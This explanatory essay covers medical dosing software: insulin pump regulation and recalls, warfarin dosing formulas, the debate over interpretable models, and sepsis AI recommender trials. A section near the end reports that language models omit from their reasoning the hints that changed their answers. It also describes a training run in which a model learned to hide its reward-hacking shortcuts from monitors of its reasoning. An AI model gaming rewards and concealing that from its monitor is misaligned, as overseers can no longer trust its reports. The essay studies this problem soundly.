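The FDA regulates software that recommends insulin doses separately from software that delivers insulin automatically. Its *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018) requires companies that sell dosing-advice software to describe how the software generates its recommendations and show that users understand them. In 2022, the FDA cleared the mealtime calculator of Insulet's Omnipod 5 pump system under this rule.

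The rules for automatic controllers contain neither requirement. They date from December 2019, when the FDA authorised Tandem's Control-IQ, the predecessor of Control-IQ+, and they appear in the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). They require:

- clinical data from realistic use by the people the product is for, and further data after it goes on sale if the FDA considers that necessary
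- a study showing that users can operate the system safely
- safe treatment when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump, or receives data outside the permitted bounds
- a stored record of critical events
- training for users and health professionals
- labelling that reports the clinical results, including how often severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis occurred, and names any group for whom the system is unsafe

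These requirements lead to limits that a user can understand without knowing how the controller works. If the Omnipod 5 receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it delivers no more than the preprogrammed background rate, according to a clearance summary published by Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy. The sensor maker Dexcom notes that Control-IQ+ carries a warning against use by anyone who weighs less than 20 pounds (9 kg) or needs less than 5 units of insulin a day.

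The FDA requires a log of at least the commands to the pump, the pump's confirmations, malfunctions, alarms, the user's responses to alarms, and lost connections. This is partly so that people can find the causes of malfunctions. But the log does not have to include glucose readings or the controller's predictions. An investigator with only the required log could learn that the controller ordered 1.35 units at 3:10 a.m. and that the pump delivered them, but not what glucose level the controller had predicted. The sensor's own records might supply the readings, but not the prediction.

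Knowing how the system generally behaves is more useful than an explanation of each dose, which would be of little use to a sleeping user. Someone who doesn't know that the pump gives corrections automatically might add a manual one and take too much insulin. The FDA's training requirement addresses this gap in knowledge, which resembles the pilots' ignorance of MCAS.

### The evidence of benefit

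In a six-month trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019, Sue Brown and colleagues tested the closed-loop system Control-IQ on 168 people aged 14 or older with type 1 diabetes. They randomly assigned 112 participants to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and sensor without it. The share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day, a figure Dexcom now uses in its marketing. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, and one person using Control-IQ had ketoacidosis.

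A 13-week trial of Control-IQ+ in 319 adults with type 2 diabetes, published in the same journal in 2025, found a similar benefit. Time in the target range rose from 48% to 64% with the automatic system and from 51% to 52% without it.

These trials are good evidence that the systems control glucose better than the alternatives did, and stronger evidence than any explanation of the algorithm would be. But they are too small to reveal rare software faults. When the FDA authorised Control-IQ, it said that "incorrect and inappropriate calculation" could still occur despite the reliability assessment, MobiHealthNews reported.

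### The Omnipod 5 decimal point

In November 2023 Insulet began a recall of its Omnipod 5 app for Android phones. If a user changed a suggested dose to less than one unit and typed the decimal point first, the app could ignore the point. An entry of ".2" could become 2 units, and ".20" could become 20, according to the FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*. The recall covered 28,919 devices. Insulet had received two reports of injuries and none of deaths.

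For a person with a correction factor of 40, the 1.8 extra units in the ".2" case could lower glucose by 72 mg/dL, for example from 120 to 48, which is below the hypoglycaemia threshold of 70.

The dosing formula was correct. Insulet's *Medical Device Correction* (2023) explains that the wrong number appeared on the screen where the user confirmed the dose and again during delivery. The company told users to type a zero before the decimal point and check the amount, and it released a corrected app on 7 December.

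Showing the dose on screen probably limited the harm and helped Insulet discover the fault, since the first reports came from users. But it did not protect everyone, because people who have just typed a number tend to assume the screen shows it correctly. The app could have asked for a second confirmation when a dose was ten times the suggested one. An upper limit might have stopped a dose of 20 units but not one of 2 units, which is an ordinary dose.

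If the two reports are complete, the fault injured about one user in 14,000. A trial with 112 people on the system would have had less than a 1% chance of recording such an injury. *AI Analytics' FDA recall Z-2016-2025* describes a related fault in which the iPhone version did not recognise a comma as a decimal separator.

### Faults that a dose display would not expose

In February 2025 Tandem found an error in the dosing software of some of its pumps. When the sensor loses contact, the software fills in the missing readings. For instance, if glucose was 260 mg/dL before the gap and 220 after it, the software could fill in three missing readings as 250, 240 and 230. The faulty version misestimated the trend if the level was above 255 at the start or end of the gap, and could then deliver too much or too little insulin. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable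 Technology* (2025) lists 63 affected units and gives no number of injuries. Tandem told users to turn off the automatic control and keep using the pump.

A user who saw "1.35 units" on the screen would have had no reason to suspect this error, because the dose was plausible and could have been calculated correctly from the wrong glucose trend. An engineer might have found the error by graphing the readings the software had filled in next to the real ones. Another fault in Control-IQ+ could trigger an unexpected automatic correction with a newer sensor. RegDataLab (2025) lists 122,958 units in the recall for that fault. Users could have seen the dose in their history, but only after the pump had begun to deliver it.

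Software faults unrelated to dose calculation have also stopped insulin delivery. In 2024 an update to Tandem's iPhone app made it crash and restart repeatedly. Each restart increased wireless traffic with the pump, which drained the pump's battery until it shut down. The recall covered 85,863 devices, with 224 reported injuries and no deaths by 15 April 2024, according to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*. In 2025 the software of another Tandem pump, the Mobi, could wrongly detect a motor problem and stop insulin delivery. MedTech Dive reports four serious injuries.

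A recall announced in November 2026 involves the largest number of injuries. Some of Tandem's Mobi pumps falsely detect a blockage and suspend insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), which does not say whether software causes the false alarms.

| Fault | Reported injuries | Would a clear dose display expose it? |
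|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 app ignores a decimal point | 2 | Yes, if the user checks before confirming |
| Tandem pump misjudges glucose trend after a gap | No figure given | No, the dose can look normal |
| Tandem app drains the pump's battery | 224 | No, the dose calculation is not at fault |
| Mobi pump wrongly detects a motor problem | 4 serious | At most that insulin has stopped |
| Mobi pump wrongly detects a blockage | 1,248 serious | At most that insulin has stopped |

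The counts cannot be compared as rates because the recalls covered different numbers of pumps over different periods, and a report does not prove that the fault caused the injury. Still, most of the reported injuries involved pumps that stopped delivering insulin, and a better explanation of how the controller calculates doses would not have prevented them.

Users in that situation need an alarm that they notice and can trust. In the blockage fault, the alarm reports the wrong cause, and a user who believes it may replace a working tube. Alarms can also fail to reach the user. According to AONL (2025), an organisation of nurse leaders, the FDA warned in February 2025 that some people had not received or heard alerts from diabetes devices that depend on smartphones, which may have contributed to serious harm, including deaths.

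## Warfarin dosing and the case for interpretable models

Warfarin is a tablet that doctors prescribe to slow blood clotting and prevent strokes and other harm from clots. Its full effect takes several days to appear, whereas an insulin user can see within hours whether a dose worked. Researchers have published formulas that predict the right warfarin dose, compared them with machine-learning models and tested them in clinical trials. There is such direct evidence on whether an interpretable model is good enough for few other high-stakes decisions.

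### Why the dose is hard to predict

A patient who takes too much warfarin may bleed, and one who takes too little may have a stroke. The range of safe doses is narrow, and complications from badly chosen doses are among the most common reasons for emergency room visits, according to *Clinical Model for Predicting Warfarin Sensitivity* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2019).

Doctors monitor warfarin with a blood test called the INR, which measures how slowly the blood clots. Someone who takes no blood thinner scores about 1, and most patients on warfarin should score between 2 and 3. Doctors usually start with about 5 mg a day, repeat the test at least weekly and adjust the dose. Some patients need less than 2 mg a day. Johnson, Caudle and colleagues (2016), in *Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium (CPIC) Guidelines for Pharmacogenetics-guided Warfarin dosing*, mention one who needed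 20 mg.

Two genes explain part of the difference. VKORC1 carries the instructions for the enzyme that warfarin blocks, and people with the "A" version of this gene need less of the drug. CYP2C9 carries the instructions for an enzyme that breaks warfarin down. Its standard version is \*1, and the \*2 and \*3 versions work more slowly. Based on the elimination rates Johnson and colleagues list, half of a dose is gone after about 37 hours in a person with two \*1 copies and about 92 hours in a person with two \*3 copies, so a daily dose that suits the first person would build up in the second.

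### The 2009 formula, line by line

The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium pooled patient records from research groups in several countries. It fitted a dosing formula to 4,043 patients, tested it on 1,009 others, and published it in *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009). The formula adds up a score and squares it to get the weekly dose in milligrams.

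Suppose a 60-year-old white patient is 175 cm tall and weighs 80 kg. He has one A copy of VKORC1 and two \*1 copies of CYP2C9, and he takes amiodarone, a heart medicine that slows the breakdown of warfarin.

| Term | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 5.6044 |
| Age in decades | −0.2614 × 6 | −1.5684 |
| Height in cm | 0.0087 × 175 | +1.5225 |
| Weight in kg | 0.0128 × 80 | +1.0240 |
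| One A copy of VKORC1 | | −0.8677 |
| Two \*1 copies of CYP2C9 | | 0 |
| Amiodarone | | −0.5503 |
| Total | | 5.1645 |

The square of 5.1645 is 26.7 mg a week, or 3.8 mg a day.

In other patients, two A copies of VKORC1 lower the score by 1.6974, and the slower versions of CYP2C9 lower it by 0.5211 to 2.3312. Medicines that speed up warfarin's breakdown raise the score by 1.1816. The formula also makes small deductions for a missing genetic test and for patients recorded as Asian, Black, or of mixed or unknown race.

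A nurse would need a calculator for this but could still check every line. If someone entered an 80 kg patient's weight in pounds, as 176, the dose would rise to 5.8 mg a day. Many patients take that much, so the total alone would not look suspicious, but the weight line would show +2.25 instead of +1.02.

The squaring makes the formula harder to read than a plain sum, because no term has a fixed effect in milligrams. Amiodarone lowers this patient's dose by 0.86 mg a day, but would lower it by 0.99 mg if he had no A copy of VKORC1. *Use of pharmacogenetic and clinical factors to predict the therapeutic dose* (2008), by Brian Gage and colleagues, gives a rival formula whose terms multiply the dose. Amiodarone therefore lowers any patient's dose by 22%, and each decade of age lowers it by 7%.

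The consortium counted a prediction as accurate if it came within 20% of the dose that eventually worked. Among patients who needed 21 mg a week or less, the formula was accurate for 49.4%, compared with 33.3% for a version without genetic data. Among those who needed 49 mg or more, the figures were 24.8% and 7.2%. Genetic data improved the predictions, but the formula was still inaccurate for about three out of four high-dose patients, so doctors had to keep measuring the INR.

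### How machine learning compared

The consortium tried 14 models. The two best were linear regression, the method behind the published formula, and support vector regression, a newer method that can fit more complicated patterns but is harder to follow. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reported that they did equally well when both used the clinical and genetic data.

In later comparisons on the same data, machine learning had a small advantage at most. In 2015 Liu, Li and colleagues compared linear regression with eight other methods, including a neural network, and found that three of the eight predicted doses better overall. The best, multivariate adaptive regression splines, predicted within 20% of the actual dose for 46% of patients. This method joins straight-line segments together, so it remains fairly readable. On data from Chinese patients, linear regression came first among seven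 methods, which were all accurate for 52% to 58% of patients.

These gaps are probably narrow because every method had the same few inputs. *Pharmacogenomics of CYP2C9* estimates that the two genes, age and body size together typically predict about half of the variation in dose. Much of the rest depends on things the records leave out, such as how much vitamin K patients eat and whether they take their tablets, and a more complicated model cannot make up for that missing information.

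### Three trials of genotype-guided dosing

Better dose predictions do not necessarily help patients, because doctors correct a bad first dose within weeks. Three randomised trials tested whether the genetic information improved treatment: EU-PACT (Pirmohamed and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2013), COAG (Kimmel and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2013) and GIFT (Gage and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2017).

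| Trial | Patients | Comparison group's dose | Main outcome | With genes | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU-PACT | 455 in the UK and Sweden | Standard schedule | Time with INR in range, 12 weeks | 67.4% | 60.3% |
| COAG | 1,015 in the US | Formula without genes | Time with INR in range, 4 weeks | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| GIFT | 1,597 in the US, aged 65 or over, having a hip or knee replaced | Formula without genes | Major bleeding, INR of 4 or more, a clot in a vein, or death | 10.8% | 14.7% |

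EU-PACT used the consortium's formula, with larger doses on the first three days. Its comparison group got a largely fixed schedule, so part of the benefit it found may have come from accounting for weight and other medicines rather than genetic data. In COAG, both groups were dosed by formula, so the trial isolated the effect of the genetic data, and it found no benefit.

GIFT made the same kind of comparison and found a difference. It used genetic results to guide the dose for up to 11 days, compared with five in COAG, and it tested for a variant in a third gene. But most of the difference came from INR readings of 4 or more, which 56 patients had with genetic dosing and 77 had without it. A high reading is a warning sign but often causes no harm. Major bleeding occurred in two patients with genetic dosing and eight without it, which are small numbers to rely on.

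### A readable formula that was wrong for Black patients

COAG's results differed by race, which the overall result did not show. Black patients, who made up about a quarter of the trial, spent 35.2% of the time in range with genetic dosing and 43.5% without it. For everyone else the figures were 48.8% and 46.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The combined rate of bleeding, clots and very high INR readings did not differ significantly between the trial's two dosing groups, so the trial showed that Black patients had worse control with genetic dosing but did not prove that it caused more injuries.

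The formula in COAG used VKORC1 and only two versions of CYP2C9, \*2 and \*3. Johnson and colleagues list four other versions, \*5, \*6, \*8 and \*11, which also lower the dose a patient needs and occur mostly in people of African ancestry. A laboratory that tests only for \*2 and \*3 will report a person with \*8 as having two normal copies of the gene.

The consortium's formula has the same gap. For a Black patient who otherwise matches the man in the table, it gives 3.4 mg a day, because it deducts 0.2760 for race. If he carries \*8, and \*8 slows the enzyme as much as \*2 does, the right dose would be 2.7 mg and the formula would overdose him by about 25%. The race term probably stands in for the average effect of variants that the formula omits, in which case a Black patient who carries none of them would get too low a dose.

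The omission was easy to find because anyone can see that \*8 is not in the formula's list of terms. Researchers could also add a candidate variant as another term and measure how much the formula improved. Minoli Perera and colleagues did this in *The Lancet* in 2013 with a variant called rs12777823, which lowers the dose many African Americans need. Adding it to the consortium's formula increased the share of dose variation that the formula explained in African Americans by 21%, relative to the original. A variant in another gene, CALU, is associated with a 14.5% higher dose and is common in African Americans but very rare in white people.

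However, being able to read the formula did not prevent the problem, even though several studies of the missing CYP2C9 variants appeared before COAG enrolled its first patient. The formula did not show which variants were missing, so researchers had to collect DNA and dosing data from Black patients to identify them. They could have compared those doses with a neural network's predictions just as well. Researchers still have much of this work to do, since the known variants in VKORC1, CYP2C9 and a third gene explain only about 10% of dose variation in African Americans and about 35% in white people, according to Johnson and colleagues.

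### The argument for interpretable models

Rudin argues that models like the warfarin formula should be the rule for high-stakes decisions. One of her premises is that post-hoc explanations don't fully match the models they explain. Part of her argument for this is that if an explanation matched a black box on every input, nobody would need the black box, so a separate, simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere.

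This argument holds for an explanation of the whole model, but an explanation of one decision can be exactly true, like the counterfactual about the courier's newer photo. Rudin replies that such counterfactuals do not help people combine the model's output with facts it lacks. A doctor who prescribes warfarin often has to do that, because the formula covers amiodarone but not, for instance, the antifungal drug fluconazole, which also slows warfarin's breakdown. The doctor can see that fluconazole is missing from the formula and lower the dose. If a black box gave only the dose and a note that it would have been higher without amiodarone, the doctor could not tell whether the software had already allowed for fluconazole.

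The fidelity premise is even stronger for images. Rudin shows two heat maps of a photograph of a husky, one marking the evidence for "husky" and the other the evidence for "flute". They look almost the same, because such maps tend to highlight edges whichever label they are explaining. A map of two faces could also look the same for "same person" as for "different people", in which case a courier could not use it to contest a lockout.

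The other main premise is that people assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without showing that one exists. Rudin criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that plots the trade-off as a smooth curve with no data behind it. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different methods varied in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team found errors in the data by reading the models, and fixing those errors improved the predictions much more than changing methods did.

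In criminal justice, US courts predict reoffending with COMPAS, a commercial program that takes more than 130 inputs. A model with three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about equally well in Broward County, Florida. Longer lists of inputs also create more chances for error. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 8% of forms with the eight entries that the warfarin formula needs.

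Warfarin supports this premise well, since years of attempts with more complicated methods have gained little. Face recognition is a weaker case for it, because a single pixel, unlike height or age, means nothing by itself, and neural networks have improved face matching enormously. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) accept that deep learning leads in computer vision but maintain that one can almost always find an accurate interpretable model, even there.

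Advocates of interpretable models find their best evidence in a type of neural network that Rudin's group developed to identify bird species. It compares parts of a photo with parts of its training photos, so it can show, for example, which training photo had a similar head. It was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. But a neural network still judges the similarity, and Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that the system can match parts that look nothing alike to a person. Sorting birds into 200 species is also much easier than telling apart millions of people, many of whom look similar.

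From these premises, Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, and suggests a law banning black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. This law would ban an opaque warfarin program that did no better than the formula. It would allow face recognition networks until somebody builds an interpretable model that performs as well, so it would not have helped Osorio or the courier.

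A weaker rule would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Rudin acknowledges that companies have little reason to develop simple models, which are hard to charge for, and that an overly broad ban could discourage useful products. One remedy would be to pay developers a lump sum and publish the model. The warfarin formula was developed in a similar way, with support from the US National Institutes of Health.

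### The case for validation instead

The philosopher Alex John London argued in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019 that medicine should not sacrifice accuracy for explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They trust these drugs because trials showed they work. Theories about how treatments work have often turned out to be wrong, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that a treatment is safe.

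US regulators approved warfarin for human use in 1954, but researchers did not identify the enzyme it blocks until the 1970s. In the meantime, doctors dosed it by measuring how slowly patients' blood clotted.

One reply is that a model can pass validation because of a pattern that would make it dangerous in use. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-based model trained on the same records had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthma patients in the records had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, said in 2015 that the team decided not to use it because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could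 see.

Reading one rule exposed the danger without putting anyone at risk. London could answer that accuracy on old records is poor validation and that a trial of the actual decisions would also have exposed the danger, but the trial would have done so only after the hospital had sent some asthma patients home.

The COAG result supports both sides. The trial found a problem that readers of the formula had not acted on, which supports London's argument. But the average result showed no difference, and the worse anticoagulation control among Black patients appeared only because the investigators compared groups, and no trial is large enough to compare every group that might matter.

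London's argument is also hard to extend beyond medicine. Patients and doctors want the same result, and a patient who gets the right dose has little to contest. But a courier locked out of his account needs grounds to challenge the decision, and knowing that the software is right 99% of the time doesn't give him any.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a different objection in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. They agree with Rudin that current post-hoc explanations are unreliable, but conclude that hospitals should test models thoroughly instead of demanding explanations of individual decisions. When software detects pneumonia on an X-ray, a heat map may highlight part of the lung, but the doctor still has to guess whether the software responded to fluid, the edge of a rib or something else there. The doctor will tend to assume it was the feature a doctor would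 look for, so the map makes the diagnosis look justified without giving any reason to believe it.

They do think explanations are useful for checking a model as a whole. Rudin describes a network that relied on the word "portable" printed on chest X-rays, which indicated the type of machine rather than anything about the patient. Heat maps over many images can expose a shortcut like that, even if a doctor cannot use one map to decide whether to trust a diagnosis.

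Their criticism arguably applies to explanations of black boxes and not to interpretable models. The doctor can read the warfarin calculation itself, so there is no need to guess how the formula produced the dose. This answers the problem of fidelity, but people can also misuse a model they can read. When Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked volunteers to estimate apartment prices with a model's help, those who could see a simple model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

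The two sides disagree less in practice than their conclusions suggest. If an interpretable model performs equally well, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the black box, because he objects only to losing accuracy. If no interpretable model performs as well, even the law that Rudin proposes would allow the black box. They still disagree about how hard a developer must look for an interpretable model first. The proposal to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives seems the best way to settle that, since it forces the developer to look and patients lose nothing by it.

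### Written reasons from language models

Many current language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A model can therefore give a warfarin dose with its reasons in plain English, but as with the driving models that write out their reasons, the text may leave out what actually determined the answer. It may not, then, remove the need for a formula.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to test questions, such as a note that a professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and the hints were artificial, but the method is a direct test of fidelity because the researchers knew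 what had changed the answer.

Training can make these omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways to get a high score without properly doing the task. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

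Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run, Google excluded the reasoning from grading, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although the run was small and Google did not use it for any released model.

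The same thing could happen without an accident. If a lender trains a language model to give only lawful reasons for refusing loans, the model may learn to omit a customer's ethnicity from its reasons but still use it in its decisions. A regulator who read only the reasons would think the model had improved.

Written reasoning is still useful for finding faults. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring actions and final answers alone, but warns that changes in training could weaken this advantage. People can investigate a shortcut if the reasoning mentions one, but the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that the model took none.

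A hospital could check a stated reason by experiment. If the model's output gives amiodarone as the reason for a 3.8 mg dose, staff can delete amiodarone from the record, rerun the model several times and see whether the dose rises to about 4.7 mg, as it would under the formula. A simpler solution is to have the language model collect the patient's details and use the formula to calculate the dose. The model could still misread the weight, but the doctor would see the weight used and the exact calculation.

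## Do explanations help doctors catch a wrong dose? Experiments in sepsis care

A doctor who prescribes warfarin can check the dose against the INR, a measure of how long blood takes to clot, but no test shows whether a sepsis patient got the right treatment. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, often because blood pressure falls too low to supply them with enough blood. Several research teams have used sepsis to study whether doctors notice when software recommends a wrong dose, and whether explanations help.

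Doctors mainly adjust intravenous fluids, which add volume to the blood, and vasopressors, such as noradrenaline, which narrow the blood vessels. Both raise blood pressure, but too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can cause irregular heart rhythms. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) reports that it remains unclear how much fluid to give and whether to start vasopressors early or try fluids first. Heart failure or kidney damage can make the choice harder.

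### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, described software that recommends doses of both treatments. The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, but the researchers could not let software learn by trial and error on patients, so they built it from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston. It works in five steps:

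1. It divides each patient's record into four-hour blocks, using 48 variables such as age, heart rate and laboratory results.
2. It sorts the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients, called states.
3. It divides the doses of each treatment into five levels, which gives 25 combinations.
4. It counts how often each combination, in each state, led to each other state, to death or to survival.
5. It assigns +100 points to a patient who survives and −100 to one who dies, then finds the combination with the highest expected score in each state.

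Suppose that in one state, 80% of patients who got a high dose of fluid survived and 20% died. The high dose scores 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. If only 70% survived with a low dose, that dose scores 40, so the software recommends the high one and values the state at 60. It can then use that value to score earlier treatments. A treatment that leads to this state 60% of the time, and otherwise to a state valued at 20, scores 0.99 × (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20) = 43.6. The factor of 0.99 makes later outcomes count slightly less.

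The result is a table of 750 rows, each with one dose of fluid and one of vasopressor. A person could read the whole table, but a row does not show why its doses are best, because that depends on data from thousands of patients and on every state that might follow.

The researchers tested the table on the records of 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States. They estimated an average score of 84.5 for the software's choices and 56.9 for the doctors'. The software recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it would have given vasopressor 30% of the time instead of 17%. Patients died least often when their doctors' doses happened to match the software's recommendations.

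### Why past records are weak evidence

No doctor had treated those patients on the software's advice, so the researchers had to estimate its score mainly from patients whose doctors happened to make the choices it recommended. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed how misleading such estimates can be. Their team included three of the AI Clinician's creators and used a similar model and an overlapping set of Boston records.

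In its strict form, the method counts a patient only if the doctor and the software agree in every four-hour block. The average stay in the data was 13 blocks, and if they agree 60% of the time, the chance that they agree in all 13 is about 1 in 770. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 counted on average, and their stays were less than a third as long as normal. Komorowski and colleagues used a softer version that discards no patients, but a single disagreement still reduces a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal.

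With one version of the method, Gottesman and colleagues found that never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to be the best policy. The estimate for that policy was based only on patients who had received neither treatment, and they were less sick to begin with.

The low death rate among patients whose doses matched the recommendations is not good evidence either. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own model, but also when they replaced its recommendations with random doses or no treatment. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so the pattern can appear even when the recommendations are worthless.

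The choice of states can also change the advice. When the team re-sorted the same records into 100 groups from different random starting points, the new recommendations matched the original ones only 26% of the time.

Jeter and colleagues raised related objections to the AI Clinician in 2019. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that these critics had tested a different model on only 5,366 patients. They added that if the software had merely favoured patients who needed no drugs, it would have recommended no drugs, but it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This reasonably answers one objection but does not show that patients would do better on the software's doses. Komorowski's team agreed that the system was "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device.

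As of April 2026, no hospital had adopted a treatment recommender of this kind, according to Sivaraman and colleagues. If one did, patients' safety would depend heavily on the doctor who reviewed each dose.

### A ranking that did not change the doses

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors each worked through 16 cases on a computer, the first four for practice. The doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. For some patients they saw only the medical data. For others they also saw what other doctors had given similar patients, the dose the AI Clinician recommended, or that dose with a feature importance ranking.

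| Added to the medical data | Average shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI Clinician's dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI Clinician's dose and ranking | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts measure how far doses moved, up or down, from those that doctors chose with the medical data alone. The software's advice had a statistically significant effect on the doses of both treatments, but showing doctors other doctors' doses did not. Adding the ranking did not increase the advice's influence.

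The ranking's content may be part of the reason. It listed the five measurements on which the patient came closest to the average for their state. A doctor could learn from it why the software had put the patient in that state, but not why patients in that state should get that dose. Several doctors said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible.

The doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5. Those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely. A company that asks doctors whether they like its explanations may therefore learn little about how the explanations affect prescriptions.

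This experiment measured how much the advice changed doctors' doses, not whether it improved them. A good explanation should make doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less, and these effects could cancel out in an average. To separate them, researchers need to know which advice is bad.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, solved this problem by inventing the AI's advice. They put 38 physicians, one at a time, in a mock intensive-care room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients, for a total of 228 trials. The supposed AI gave safe recommendations in 152 trials and unsafe ones in the other 76, where it recommended far too much or too little of a drug.

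The physicians chose their own doses first. Then a screen showed the recommendation with four explanations:

- a description in words of how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five inputs that mattered most
- the three past cases that had most influenced the recommendation

The physicians could revise their doses. They also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

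The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if it includes physicians who asked for the opinion of a senior colleague, who would probably have caught the error. The paper's abstract gives only the 92% and compares it with the 29%, but the 29% does not include requests for help, so the like-for-like comparison is with the 83%.

Junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of trials and senior ones in 28%. When those requests are counted as catches, both groups caught more than 90% of the unsafe doses. In one unsafe trial per physician, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two junior physicians gave in and accepted a dose they had meant to stop.

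A third of the recommendations were unsafe, far more than any hospital would tolerate. If only 1 in 100 were unsafe and physicians behaved the same way, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones, along with 287 safe ones. In practice they might catch fewer unsafe ones, because people who rarely see a failure tend to stop watching for one, as the NTSB warned after the Tempe crash.

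The experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped, because every recommendation came with all four. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) gives indirect evidence from usable recordings of 19 of the physicians. On average, their eyes rested on the AI screen 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation. Their eyes rested on the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe. This is no clear difference, though the sample was too small to rule out a real one. Festor and colleagues also report that the physicians did not look back at the chart or monitor significantly more after unsafe advice.

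The physicians may not have needed the explanations. One unsafe recommendation was to increase vasopressors dramatically for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. An intensive-care doctor can reject that from training alone. Explanations might be more useful against subtle errors, such as a dose that suits most patients but not the one being treated. The experiment did not include any errors of this kind.

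### Advice that doctors adapt

Software can also make less extreme errors in hard cases, where several treatments are defensible. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied such cases with a different program. For each patient, the program finds 100 similar past patients, compares death rates under each treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest rate.

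This program's choices seemed better overall than the doctors' on the records of 6,928 patients, but the advantage disappeared in some complex cases, such as those where the plausible treatments differed widely. Both results are uncertain because the team estimated them with the kind of method that Gottesman and colleagues had criticised.

The researchers then recruited 228 US critical care physicians and showed each four to six complex cases based on real patients. Five experienced specialists had rated every possible treatment, and the researchers counted a decision as optimal if it had the top rating for that case. Each physician got one type of advice on every case except one, chosen at random, which they decided without advice.

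| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

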